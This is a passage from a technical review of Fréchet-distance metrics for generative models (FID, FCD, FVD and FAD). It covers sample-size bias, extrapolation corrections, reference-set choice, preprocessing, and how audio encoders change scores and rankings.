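The rule works well for samples of 5,000 or more molecules, is slightly off at 500 (just below ChemNet's 512 dimensions), and fails for the two smallest samples. Even an unlimited sample would score about 0.01 because the reference statistics contain errors.

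Preuer and colleagues concluded that 5,000 molecules are enough, since 0.42 is close to zero and hardly varies between draws. But a bias of a few tenths makes up a larger share of the score for better generators, so whether it is small enough depends on which generators are being compared. In their ranking, which used 10,000 molecules per generator, it makes no difference for the models tuned to a single protein, which scored between 24 and 48. The best generator, however, scored 1.62, and real molecules scored 0.22, about a seventh as much.

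For FVD, Unterthiner and colleagues randomly drew pairs of non-overlapping subsets from BAIR, 50 times for each subset size. The FVD between subsets stayed above zero even though both came from the same data. The standard errors at each size were small, and the team concluded that a comparison is accurate as long as every model is scored on the same number of videos.

Kilgour and colleagues tested how many clips FAD needs for a stable score. They distorted music in many ways, scored different subsets of between 100 and 10,000 five-second clips, and divided the variance of the scores across subsets by their mean. Scores were too unstable to use with 100 clips but became usable at about 300 clips, or 25 minutes of audio. They considered about 5,000 clips, or seven hours, ideal. The test could not detect bias because it measured only the spread between subsets, which would be zero if every subset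 of 300 clips scored two points too high. Each clip has nine overlapping windows, so 300 clips give 2,700 embeddings, but these carry less information than 2,700 independent ones.

A small standard deviation does not mean the score is accurate. With 128 dimensions, 5,000 items and an exactly known reference, the bias is about 0.85, but the standard deviation of the covariance term is below 0.03, according to a bound proved by Chen and colleagues. Bińkowski and colleagues saw the same pattern with real images. The FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10 was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, with a standard deviation under 0.5. They warned that such small standard deviations could mislead people into thinking they had found the true value.

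### How bias can reverse a ranking

Using the same $N$ for every model would solve the problem if every model had the same bias, but a model's bias depends on its output. Take again a generator with the right mean but only a fraction $c$ of the proper spread. With identity covariance and an exactly known reference, its expected score is about

$$(1-c)^2d+\frac{c^2d}{N}+\frac{c\,d(d+1)}{4N}.$$

The first term is the true distance, and the other two are bias. A narrower cloud has smaller estimation errors, so the bias shrinks along with $c$. With 128 dimensions, a perfect generator ($c=1$) has a true score of 0 and one with $c=0.98$ has a true score of 0.05. With 1,000 items from each generator, the expected scores are 4.26 for the perfect generator and 4.22 for the flawed one, so the flawed one gets the better score. With 5,000 items, they are 0.85 and 0.88, so the perfect generator gets the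 better score.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the general argument. FID is a smooth function of averages over generated images. When an average misses its true value slightly, the curvature of the function turns the random error into a systematic one, whose size is proportional to the variance of the average. That variance falls as $1/N$, so

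$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N]\approx\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}.$$

$K$ depends on the curvature and on how much the generator's output varies, and both differ between generators. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against $1/N$ for several image generators, they got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. These slopes are hard to compare because the models produced different kinds of pictures. For a better test, they trained two generators of identical design separately on the same portraits. The two lines crossed, so one model scored better at small $N$ and the other at large $N$.

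Even a large sample can produce the wrong ranking. Bińkowski and colleagues built an artificial example with 2,048 dimensions in which FID consistently ranked two models in the wrong order with 50,000 samples.

Bias can reverse the ranking of two models only when the true gap between them is smaller than the difference between their biases. It could explain a gap of a few per cent between two leading models, but it cannot plausibly explain a gap between an FCD of 1.62 and one of 24. Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a fixed $N$ is reliable is therefore too strong as practical advice.

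### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists (MMD has one). But because the bias is nearly a straight line in $1/N$, a developer can estimate the line and remove most of it. Chong and Forsyth do this as follows:

1. Generate a pool of images, 50,000 in their experiments, and encode them all.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 up to the whole pool.
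3. For each size, shuffle the pool, take that many embeddings from the front, and compute FID against the fixed reference statistics.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores, with $1/N$ on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the line's height at $1/N=0$, which corresponds to an infinite sample.

Suppose a model scores 12 with 5,000 images and 11 with 10,000. Doubling the number of images halves $1/N$ and lowers the score by one point. Reducing $1/N$ the rest of the way to zero would lower it by one more, giving a corrected score of 10.

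The score for infinitely many images can't be measured directly, so Chong and Forsyth tested the extrapolation by using pools of 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000. The predictions were close to the measured scores. Spacing the sample sizes evenly in $1/N$ instead of $N$ worked less well, because it puts most of the points at small sizes, where scores are noisy.

Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) applied the method to FAD in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*. They found that FAD also falls as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the music generator and the encoder. Straight lines fitted the scores reasonably well. They noted that papers introducing well-known music generators, such as MusicLM and MusicGen, typically did not disclose their sample sizes, so readers cannot tell how much bias the published scores contain.

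How much bias the extrapolation removes depends on how the subsets are drawn. In Chong and Forsyth's algorithm, no image appears twice in the same subset, so a subset of 5,000 behaves like 5,000 fresh images from the generator. Gui and colleagues describe sampling audio frames "randomly with replacement". If the same frame can recur within a subset, larger subsets converge on the statistics of the pool, which has its own sampling error. The line then extrapolates to the pool's ordinary score, which still contains the bias. In the example with 128 dimensions and a pool of 5,000, extrapolation would remove nearly all of the 0.85 without replacement, but almost none with replacement.

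Either way, extrapolation corrects only for the size of the generated set. If the reference set is small, its errors stay in the score.

A straight line also leaves out the parts of the bias that fall faster than $1/N$, which matter when $N$ is not far above $d$. Chen and colleagues tested this with artificial 5,000-dimensional Gaussians and a true distance of 5. With 100,000 samples, the ordinary calculation gave 37.9. Linear extrapolation, whose smallest subsets had only as many items as there were dimensions, gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. Fitting a curve with a $1/N^2$ term gave 6.9, and adding a $1/N^3$ term gave 4.8.

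Chen and colleagues also introduced a method that estimates the successive error terms directly from separate batches of samples, which gave 4.9. This method had the lowest average error on seven ImageNet generators with Inception embeddings and 50,000 images. A version of the $1/N^2$ fit that gives less weight to noisy small samples needed 10,000 images to match linear extrapolation with 50,000. All the corrections took two seconds or less on average, a negligible time compared with generating the images.

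### Library size in drug discovery

*How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (Özcelik and Grisoni, 2025) is the largest study of sample size for FCD, covering about a billion generated molecules. Özcelik and Grisoni trained three kinds of network to write SMILES strings on 1.5 million molecules from the ChEMBL database. They then fine-tuned each network on 320 molecules known to act on one of three proteins, repeated this five times with different molecules, and generated a million designs from every fine-tuned model.

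As a library grew from 100 designs to a million, its FCD to the fine-tuning molecules fell, levelling off only above 10,000 designs. Studies in the field typically generate 1,000 or 10,000. When the pretrained models' designs were compared with their own training data, FCD levelled off only above 1,000,000 designs. Özcelik and Grisoni suggest that this is because the pretraining molecules are so varied. This fits the theory, since more varied output gives the score a larger bias. The pretrained models' designs may also be closer to their reference, which would make even a small remaining bias visible.

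Özcelik and Grisoni also scored two groups of known molecules as controls: 128 active molecules held out from fine-tuning and up to 1,280 inactive ones. The actives should have been closer to the fine-tuning set, but FCD put the inactives closer for two of the three proteins. They attribute this to the larger number of inactives. The size of ChemNet's feature space supports this explanation, because a set of 128 molecules has no variance in at least 385 of the 512 directions, while a set of 1,280 can vary in all of them. A Fréchet distance on just five molecular properties, for which 128 molecules are plenty, put the actives closer for all three proteins.

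Preuer and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 molecules in each set. Özcelik and Grisoni argue that a much smaller reference set is acceptable because the score levels off once there are enough designs. But levelling off shows only that adding more designs would not change the score. A reference set of 320 molecules also cannot span 512 dimensions, and the resulting error remains in the final value. Models scored against the same 320 molecules share much of this error, so their ranking may still be useful, but each value overstates the distance. Özcelik and Grisoni also advise comparing libraries of equal size and reporting how FCD changes with size instead of a single number. This would reveal most problems with the generated set.

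### Fewer dimensions and steadier covariances

Another remedy is to shorten the embeddings, since the bias grows with the square of their number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set varies most, and a developer can keep only the first few. *MOLPAQ* (Naqvi and Peng, 2026) does this to test a molecule generator against QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. It describes each molecule by a fingerprint of 2,048 bits that record which small substructures the molecule contains, then reduces the fingerprint to 100 components. If all dimensions had equal variance, this would cut the bias by a factor of about 400. With 5,000 molecules per set, the distance was 0.126 between two halves of QM9 and 3.405 between QM9 and the generated molecules, so sample size accounts for little of the larger distance. The paper's table labels the result FCD, although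 the calculation doesn't use ChemNet.

The 100 components kept only 58.5% of the variance in QM9, and faults in the discarded directions do not affect the score. Naqvi and Peng also chose the components from QM9 alone. If a generator produced a substructure that never occurs in QM9, PCA would give the corresponding bit no weight, because that bit does not vary in QM9.

Covariance shrinkage keeps all the dimensions but steadies the estimate. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Naqvi and Peng applied after PCA, replaces the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a blend,

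$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I,$$

where the data determine the weight $\alpha$. The second part spreads the total variance evenly over all directions, so none is left empty even when $N$ is below $d$. In exchange, shrinkage makes both sets rounder than they are and can hide real differences between them. For Naqvi and Peng it lowered the score only from 3.405 to 3.387, because 5,000 molecules already estimate a covariance of 100 components fairly well. With fewer molecules $\alpha$ would be larger, so scores from different sample sizes remain hard to compare even after shrinkage.

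## Reference sets and preprocessing

A low Fréchet distance means that the generated items are like the reference set, so it indicates good quality only if the reference set is good. Suppose an encoder produced a single number, 0 for a noisy recording and 1 for a clean one, and 40% of the reference recordings were noisy. The reference mean would be 0.6 and the variance 0.24. A generator that made only clean recordings would score $(1-0.6)^2+0.24=0.40$, which is worse than the score of 0 for a generator that made noisy recordings 40% of the time.

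The score also depends on how a developer prepares the items before passing them to the encoder. Many preparation choices that seem too minor to report can change the score by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Reference sets for music

Many papers on music generators compute FAD against MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second clips from YouTube with written captions. Gui and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to label the acoustic quality (noise and artefacts) and musical quality (composition and performance) that each caption implied. For example, one caption described a "low quality recording" of a soulful ballad, and GPT-4 labelled it low for acoustic quality and high for musical quality.

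| | High | Medium | Low | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic quality | 1% | 2% | 39% | 58% |
| Musical quality | 42% | 9% | 9% | 41% |

The 1% probably understates how many clips sound good, since a caption writer has more reason to mention hiss than its absence. A listening test gives some support to the 39%. Ten listeners rated a sample of the clips without seeing the labels, and they gave clips labelled "low" worse acoustic ratings than clips whose captions did not mention acoustic quality. Gui and colleagues also found clips that were not music, such as tutorials.

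They proposed two replacements. FMA-Pop has 4,230 songs from the Free Music Archive, the 30 most popular in each of 163 genres (some genres evidently had fewer). Despite its name, it is not a collection of pop music. MusCC has 289 professionally mixed studio songs, mostly pop or rock, with 49 from musdb18 and 240 from MoisesDB.

To see which music each reference favours, Gui and colleagues scored the MusicCaps clips one at a time, fitting a Gaussian to the embeddings of successive windows within each clip. The embeddings came from LAION CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with text. The five clips with the best scores were all pop or rock when MusCC was the reference, but included jazz and Latin music when it was FMA-Pop. Five clips are only anecdotal evidence, but the formula predicts a difference in this direction, because a good jazz recording is far from the average of a set of rock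 songs. MusCC is therefore a sensible reference for a generator meant to produce polished pop, but a poor one if the generator is meant to cover all music. FMA-Pop covers more genres, but its recordings are less uniform in quality.

The reference also affected how well these one-clip scores identified poor recordings. LAION CLAP and a similar encoder, CLAP, did worse when the reference was MusicCaps itself, possibly because that dataset contains so many poor recordings.

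Programs also differ in how they divide audio into windows. A five-second clip gives nine VGGish embeddings with Kilgour and colleagues' overlapping windows, but five with the non-overlapping 0.96-second windows that Gui and colleagues list. Readers therefore can't tell how much music a paper used from the number of embeddings alone. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that music generation still has no standard evaluation protocol, particularly for full songs with lyrics.

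### Preparing video for I3D

A video has to become a stack of frames of fixed size before I3D can process it, and each step leaves room for choice.

**Frame rate and length.** Suppose a video has 76 frames at 25 frames per second, and the developer wants a 16-frame clip. The first 16 frames cover 0.6 seconds. Taking every fifth frame covers the full three seconds but makes motion appear five times as fast. Both clips have 16 frames, so clip length alone does not distinguish them.

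**Cutting clips from long videos.** The same video files can give quite different reference sets, depending on whether a developer takes one random clip from each video or every possible clip. For example, a 20-frame video contains 5 different clips of 16 consecutive frames, and a 1,000-frame video contains 985. The longer video supplies half of the clips from this pair if the developer takes one from each, but 99.5% if the developer takes them all.

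**Resizing and compression.** Shrinking a 1,280 × 720 frame to 224 × 224 leaves about one pixel for every eighteen, so small artefacts can disappear. It also squeezes the picture horizontally unless the developer crops it first. If the real frames were lossily compressed and the generated ones were not, compression artefacts count as a difference between the sets, even though they don't reflect a flaw in the generator.

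**Very short clips.** I3D has a minimum input length, and the three-frame and six-frame clips that Henderson and Lampert (2020) used in *Unsupervised object-centric video generation and decomposition in 3D* were too short for it. They extended each clip by "ping-ponging", or joining it to its own reverse, so that frames A, B, C become A, B, C, C, B, A. This avoids the jump that would come from starting again at frame A, but half of every extended clip runs backwards. Whether a car originally drives forwards or wrongly drives in reverse, the extended clip shows it doing both, and only the order differs. The score should therefore be less sensitive to the direction of time. Their best model's FVD of 341.8 on scenes of rooms can be compared with the 1,421.6 of a rival model in the same table, but not with an FVD from ordinary clips.

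Unterthiner and colleagues computed FVD from I3D's 400 logits, but some later papers use the 1,024 values of the pooled layer just before them and still call the result FVD. I3D computes the logits from the pooled layer with a linear map, so at least 624 directions of the pooled layer have no effect on them. A fault confined to those directions raises the pooled version of FVD and leaves the original unchanged. The two versions also have different units, and the longer embedding has a larger sample-size bias.

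*Taming Video Models for 3D and 4D Generation via Zero-Shot Camera Control* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled layer to evaluate a method for moving the camera through a generated scene. The paper reduces each video to 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, and compares about 700 generated clips with as many real ones. Because the pooled layer gives 1,024 numbers per clip, a covariance fitted to 700 clips has no variance in at least 325 directions. The clips also come from only 50 or so scenes, about 14 from each, so they carry less information than 700 unrelated clips would. The paper's method scored 93.17 and the next best 97.31. Every method was treated the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but a gap of four points is small for a sample of this size.

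### Two benchmarks for molecules

FCD comes closer to having standard protocols, because two benchmarks prescribe the data and sample sizes. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) uses ChEMBL, a database of molecules that chemists have made and tested. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)* (Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues, 2020) uses part of the ZINC database, keeping only molecules that weigh 250 to 350 daltons and passed a series of chemical filters.

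| | MOSES | GuacaMol |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Test set of 176,075 molecules, or scaffold test set of 176,226 | 10,000 random molecules from the ChEMBL training data |
| Generated set | 30,000 molecules, minus the invalid ones | As many as it takes to get 10,000 valid ones |
| Reported value | FCD; lower is better | A score from 0 to 1; higher is better |

The two MOSES reference sets show how much the choice of reference matters even within one source of data. The ordinary test set is a random sample of molecules similar to the training data, whereas the scaffold test set contains only molecules whose scaffolds (their rings and the links between them) never occur in training. The training molecules score 0.008 against the ordinary set and 0.476 against the scaffold set. The best generator in the comparison, a network called CharRNN that writes SMILES one character at a time, scored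 0.073 and 0.52. Mistaking its second score for the first would make it look about seven times worse than it is. All eight generators ranked in the same order against both sets.

CharRNN's score of 0.073 may be close to the lowest possible on this test. If Polykovskiy and colleagues used the whole training set to obtain the 0.008, then by the 1/N rule even 30,000 perfect samples would score about 0.05.

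Because MOSES removes invalid molecules after generation, generators have samples of different sizes. Only 7.6% of the strings from a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical generator, were valid, so its FCD of 24.5 was computed from about 2,300 molecules. It would have come last anyway, but a generator with accurate chemistry and many invalid strings could rank lower because of sample-size bias alone. GuacaMol avoids this by sampling until it has 10,000 valid molecules.

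GuacaMol converts FCD to a score between 0 and 1:

$$S=\exp(-0.2\cdot\mathrm{FCD}).$$

To recover the distance, a reader can compute $\mathrm{FCD}=-5\ln S$. The table does this for the generators that Brown and colleagues tested.

| Generator | GuacaMol score | FCD |
|---|---|---|
| Random molecules from the dataset | 0.929 | 0.37 |
| SMILES LSTM | 0.913 | 0.46 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.863 | 0.74 |
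| Adversarial autoencoder (AAE) | 0.529 | 3.2 |
| Graph MCTS | 0.015 | 21 |
| ORGAN | 0.000 | over 38 |

The first row describes a program that copies molecules from the dataset. It got the highest score in the table although none of its molecules was new, so a good FCD needs a separate test of novelty. Its score also shows that the practical maximum is about 0.93 instead of 1. The 0.07 difference is due to sample-size bias. For two sets of 10,000 molecules, the rule fitted earlier to Preuer and colleagues' measurements predicts an FCD of 0.41, close to the 0.37 here.

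The conversion preserves the ranking of the generators but shrinks the differences between poor ones, so distances of 20 and 40 become 0.018 and 0.0003. It also makes higher values better instead of lower ones. A value of 0.9 reported as "FCD" is close to the best possible if it is a GuacaMol score, but as a distance on the ordinary MOSES test it would be worse than the result of every neural generator that Polykovskiy and colleagues tried.

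### Training data or approved drugs

Outside these benchmarks, researchers choose their own references, and some use two. In *An Evaluation of Unconditional 3D Molecular Generation Methods*, Buttenschoen, Ziv and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 molecules from each of five generators and computed FCD against both GEOM Drugs and DrugBank. GEOM Drugs contains 301,855 drug-like molecules, including the generators' training data, so comparing against it tests whether the generators learned from that data. Comparing against 2,066 approved drugs from DrugBank tests whether the output resembles real medicines.

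A generator that copied GEOM Drugs perfectly would still have a nonzero distance to DrugBank because the collections differ. The middle half of the molecular weights spans 105 daltons in GEOM Drugs and 171 in DrugBank. Buttenschoen and colleagues point out that DrugBank also has fewer than the 5,000 molecules that Preuer and colleagues recommend, so distances to it are more biased.

Against GEOM Drugs, the two best generators each had an FCD of 5.1, and the worst, GCDM, had an FCD of 45.2. Yet GCDM had the largest share of valid molecules, 95.2%, after the researchers cleaned up every generator's output, so its molecules were mostly valid but differed in kind from those in the reference set. The clean-up can affect FCD because it kept only the largest piece when a generator produced disconnected fragments. It also adjusted the positions of the atoms, but FCD does not use these because SMILES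 strings do not record them.

The same molecule can have several SMILES strings. Ethanol can be written CCO or OCC, and ChemNet, which reads characters, may give the two different embeddings. Polykovskiy and colleagues therefore convert every molecule to canonical SMILES, which gives it a single standard spelling. Some strings also mark whether a molecule is left- or right-handed. Deng, Ericksen and Gitter (2024) note in *Chemical Language Model Linker* that the MOSES data lack these marks and that models trained on the data cannot process strings that have them. If the reference set keeps the marks, part of the distance may reflect notation instead of chemistry.

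Padding is another source of variation. Software pads short strings with blanks so that it can process many strings at once. If the LSTM also processes the blanks, its final state can depend on how many there are. Using the same version of the same package for both sets removes this variation.

### When two published scores are comparable

Two scores from different papers are comparable only if all of the following match:

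- the encoder, its trained weights and the layer used;
- the reference items themselves, including the split and any filtering, since the name of a dataset is not enough;
- the number of generated items, and how the researchers selected them;
- every step of preparation, applied in the same way to real and generated items;
- the form of the result, such as a plain distance, an extrapolated one or a GuacaMol score.

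A shared label does not guarantee even the first of these. For example, Naqvi and Peng computed an "FCD" without ChemNet. Two of the 2025 papers discussed above give most, but not all, of the details.

| | Buttenschoen and colleagues (FCD) | Song and colleagues (FVD) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and layer | Version 1.2.2 of the fcd package, which fixes both | I3D trained on Kinetics, pooled layer; no software version |
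| Reference items | GEOM Drugs and DrugBank, with counts and sources | About 700 clips from the DAVIS dataset and films; no list of clips |
| Generated items | 100,000 per generator, minus invalid ones | About 700 clips from more than 50 scenes |
| Preparation | Clean-up steps and canonical SMILES | 224 × 224 pixels, 16 evenly spaced frames; no frame rate or resizing method |

Another laboratory could come close to repeating the first calculation from the paper alone. For the second, it would need the list of clips.

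When a paper leaves out such details, a reader comparing it with another paper can look for a model that both evaluated. If that model's scores differ by 50 points, a 10-point gap between the papers' new models doesn't show which is better. It is safer to obtain the generated items, or the models, and rescore everything with one program and one reference set. Scoring a sample of real data in the same run shows how low a score can realistically go.

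## What audio encoders hear and miss

The encoder determines which faults affect FAD and by how much. A fault that leaves a recording's embedding unchanged has no effect on FAD, however bad the recording sounds, while a harmless change can raise FAD if it moves the embedding.

### From a waveform to 128 numbers

Kilgour and colleagues built the original FAD on VGGish. The software prepares a recording in five steps, and each one discards something:

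1. It converts the recording to one channel with 16,000 samples per second. A digital signal can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so everything above 8,000 Hz disappears, along with all stereo information.
2. It cuts the sound into overlapping one-second windows, so no embedding covers a longer stretch than that.
3. It measures how strong each frequency is at 96 moments, 10 milliseconds apart. This keeps the magnitude of each frequency and drops its phase, which is the position of the wave within its cycle.
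4. It groups the frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, whose bands widen towards high frequencies much as human pitch perception coarsens, and takes logarithms. Detail finer than a band is lost. In the parameter file that TensorFlow (2017) published with VGGish, the bands run only from 125 to 7,500 Hz.
5. VGGish turns the resulting 6,144 values into 128 numbers.

A second of CD-quality stereo contains 88,200 samples, so the reduction is large. Much of the energy of cymbals and of the consonant "s" lies above 7,500 Hz. A generator could add a hiss at 10,000 Hz, or produce no sound above 7,500 Hz, without affecting its score. The lowest string of a bass guitar vibrates at about 41 Hz, which is too low for VGGish, so it receives only the string's overtones.

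Kilgour and colleagues name the one-second window as a key disadvantage, because it makes FAD insensitive to long-range changes within a song. Pooling the windows makes this worse, because FAD uses only their overall mean and covariance, which don't record the order of the windows or which song each came from. Cutting every song in a set into one-second pieces and shuffling them across the whole set would destroy the songs, but only the windows that straddle a join would change. If the windows didn't overlap and were cut at the same points as the pieces, FAD would not change at all.

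### How FAD responds to damaged music

Kilgour and colleagues tested FAD on Magnatagatune, a collection of 600 hours of music sampled at 16,000 Hz. They used 540 hours as the reference set and damaged the other 60 in controlled ways, such as adding noise, pops or echoes, applying filters, and changing the speed or pitch. The undamaged music scored 0.2. Music with noise too faint for most people to detect scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The score rose with the severity of nearly every kind of damage.

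Two of the tests examined the effect of information that VGGish discards. In the first, the team removed the phase of each recording and rebuilt the sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts from a guess at the phase and refines it repeatedly. FAD was 2.4 after 5 iterations and fell to about 0.31 after 500. VGGish does not receive phase, but phase errors can change the magnitudes it does receive. The short stretches of sound from which a spectrogram is computed overlap, and if their phases are inconsistent, they partly cancel when the algorithm joins them. The rebuilt sound then has different magnitudes from the original. A phase error that left the magnitudes unchanged would not affect VGGish's output.

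In the second test, the team reduced the music to mel bands and converted it back using the original phase. FAD was 2.4 with 64 bands covering the full range and 4.3 with 32. Even 256 bands left a detectable difference. VGGish's own 64 bands are therefore fine enough to register the blurring caused by another set.

These tests could not cover frequencies above 8,000 Hz because the music contained none. The team also applied each kind of damage to every clip in the same way, which shifts all the embeddings together. A generator that spoils only one clip in twenty would be harder to detect.

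### Why waveform comparison fails on speed and pitch

The usual score for cleaned-up or separated audio is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR). It splits the output into a part that matches the original recording and a part that doesn't, then compares their energies in decibels. Higher is better. Kilgour and colleagues computed both scores for the same distortions:

| Distortion | FAD (lower is better) | SDR (higher is better) |
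|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 5,000 Hz removed | 0.94 | 56 |
| Frequencies above 1,500 Hz removed | 2.39 | 48 |
| Moderate noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.94 | 26 |
| Strong noise (standard deviation 0.031) | 2.93 | 16 |
| Playing time cut by 5%, pitch rises | 0.19 | −21 |
| Playing time cut by 20%, pitch rises | 0.82 | −21 |
| Pitch lowered by a quarter of a semitone | 0.63 | −21 |
| Playing time cut by 5%, pitch preserved | 1.43 | −5 |
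| Playing time cut by 20%, pitch preserved | 2.58 | −12 |

SDR depends on the altered waveform lining up with the original. Suppose a recording contains a steady 440 Hz tone and a pitch shifter lowers it by a quarter of a semitone, to about 434 Hz. The two waves start together, but after 0.08 seconds one is at its peak while the other is in its trough. Over several seconds they agree as often as they disagree, so hardly any of the output counts as matching. A larger shift cannot make this much worse, so SDR is −21 for both slight and severe changes. FAD does not compare each clip with its original. A sped-up song still has a plausible spectrogram, and its embedding moves only as far as the spectrogram changes.

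SDR has the opposite problem with filters, because the version the team used does not penalize any difference that a fixed, short filter could produce, including the removal of treble. Music with everything above 1,500 Hz removed gets an SDR of 48, far better than music with moderate noise.

In the same table, music sped up to play in 5% less time scored 0.19, no worse than clean music, even though its pitch rose by about nine tenths of a semitone. Lowering the pitch by only a tenth of a semitone with a pitch shifter scored 0.65, slightly more than lowering it by a quarter of a semitone. The change in pitch therefore can't be the main cause of the higher scores. More likely, VGGish embeddings respond to traces that the pitch shifter leaves in the sound. Such traces would also explain why faster playback scores worse when the software preserves the pitch, which takes more processing.

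### Encoders trained for other tasks

Researchers have since replaced VGGish with encoders that accept a wider range of frequencies, longer stretches of sound or more than one channel. These encoders were also trained on different tasks, which affects what their embeddings retain. The table lists the common ones, with figures for versions used in FAD.

| Encoder | Training task | Sampling rate | Sound processed at once | Embedding size |
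|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | Classifying the sound of YouTube videos | 16 kHz | 0.96 s | 128 |
| PANNs (CNN14) | Labelling clips with 527 sound classes | 16 kHz | Whole clip | 2,048 |
| OpenL3 | Matching sound to video | 48 kHz | 1 s | 512 |
| CLAP | Matching sound to text | 44.1 kHz | 7 s | 1,024 |
| LAION-CLAP | Matching sound to text | 48 kHz | 10 s | 512 |
| MERT | Predicting hidden stretches of music | 24 kHz | 5 s | 768 |
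| EnCodec (stereo version) | Compressing sound | 48 kHz | 1 s | 128 |
| DAC | Compressing sound | 44.1 kHz | 5 s | 1,024 |

A classifier can discard anything that doesn't help tell its classes apart, such as the hiss behind a dog's bark. A compression network has to rebuild the waveform from its embedding, so training favors keeping the hiss. CLAP and LAION-CLAP keep what people mention in captions, which can include recording quality as well as instruments and mood. MERT is trained without labels and has to learn enough about music to predict masked parts of the audio.

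The first complaint about VGGish was its limited bandwidth. *Full-band General Audio Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion* (2022) calls its 16 kHz input "totally insufficient" for judging generators that produce the full range of audible frequencies, and uses OpenL3 instead. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024), which introduced the music and sound generator Stable Audio, extends this to stereo by encoding the left and right channels separately and joining the two embeddings into one of 1,024 numbers. Its results show that bandwidth strongly affects distances computed with OpenL3. On a collection of everyday sounds, the 48 kHz version of the generator AudioLDM2 had a Fréchet distance of 101 and a 16 kHz version had one of 170, even though the sound classes in the 16 kHz version's output matched the real clips better.

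Joining the left and right channels' embeddings captures stereo only partly. OpenL3 also works from magnitudes, so inverting the right channel's waveform would change neither embedding. Listeners would notice, because bass notes from the two loudspeakers would partly cancel. *SoundReactor* (2025), a system that generates sound for video, addresses this by also computing scores on the average of the two channels and on their difference, two signals that swap when one channel is inverted. *SoundReactor* also adds a separate Fréchet distance built on an encoder designed for stereo.

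OpenL3 is now a common choice for generators of music and sound. *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling* (2026) and *Live Music Diffusion Models* (2026) report OpenL3 distances, and so does *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), for a language model that also produces sound. Others use LAION-CLAP. The official evaluation code of the *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) uses a version trained on music, which the organisers chose because of earlier listening tests. *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) uses another version. Andrade and Schlecht (2026), in *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization*, also compute FAD with LAION-CLAP, to test whether an oboe recording turned into a piano resembles other piano music. Papers on generating sound for video tend to report distances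 from several classifiers. *Video Object Segmentation-Aware Audio Generation* (2025), for example, gives distances for VGGish, PANNs and PaSST, another network trained to label sounds.

A score's name does not reliably identify the encoder used. *Text-to-Audio Generation using Instruction-Tuned LLM and Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) uses "FAD" only for VGGish and "FD" for PANNs, whereas the 2022 paper on full-band synthesis used "FD" for OpenL3. Papers that use LAION-CLAP also call their score "FAD". The same encoder can also give different results in different programs, as Vinay and Lerch (2023) point out in *AquaTk*, which describes a toolkit meant to reduce this variation.

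*LiveAudio* (2026), which introduces a system that generates sound for live video, shows how much the encoder can matter. It compares eight models on the same test clips with three encoders. Six of the models appear here, with their ranks among the eight in brackets.

| Model | OpenL3 | VGGish | PANNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio | 65.85 (1st) | 0.76 (2nd) | 4.57 (1st) |
| LiveAudio | 70.97 (3rd) | 1.30 (4th) | 7.32 (4th) |
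| AudioX | 77.75 (4th) | 1.56 (6th) | 12.51 (6th) |
| V-AURA | 82.76 (5th) | 2.88 (8th) | 14.71 (7th) |
| Omni2Sound | 143.81 (7th) | 0.63 (1st) | 6.23 (3rd) |
| FRIEREN | 222.58 (8th) | 1.35 (5th) | 11.73 (5th) |

Omni2Sound ranks first with VGGish and second to last with OpenL3. The two classifiers, VGGish and PANNs, both receive 16 kHz sound and roughly agree, while OpenL3 differs. Bandwidth is a likely reason, since weak output above 8,000 Hz would considerably worsen a model's OpenL3 score but not its VGGish or PANNs score. Mono output could have a similar effect. A paper that reported only one of these columns could make Omni2Sound look like the best model or one of the worst.

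### Musical effects and outlying clips

Gui and colleagues compared encoders on music by applying five effects to 100 songs from their FMA-Pop collection: distortion (the overdriven sound of an electric guitar), a low-pass filter, reverberation, and pitch shifts up and down. They divided each score by the score of the untouched songs to make the results more comparable across encoders.

Both versions of EnCodec responded especially strongly to distortion and to the low-pass filter, as expected from a network that has to reproduce the waveform. Every encoder responded somewhat to pitch shifts, but none responded strongly to reverberation. Gui and colleagues suspect that artefacts of the pitch shifter explain part of the response to pitch, which fits the oddity in Kilgour and colleagues' results. The response to reverberation may be weak because most commercial-style recordings already contain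 plenty of it.

Gui and colleagues also used their one-clip scores on MusicCaps to look for outliers. The five clips with the highest FAD differed by encoder:

- With MERT (the fourth of its layers), they were synthetic tones that barely changed over time.
- With LAION-CLAP, they included field recordings without music, a clip of speech and single-note synthesiser sounds.
- With EnCodec, they were heavily distorted or clipped recordings.
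- With VGGish, and MusicCaps itself as the reference set, four of the five were bagpipe music.

The first three lists contain clips that a developer might well want to find, but nothing suggests that the bagpipes were badly played or recorded. Gui and colleagues point out that PANNs identified "bagpipes" most accurately of its 527 classes, and suggest that sounds which are very easy to recognise produce unusual embeddings. This makes sense for a classifier, because training rewards it for separating the classes, and a class with a distinctive sound can end up far from the others.

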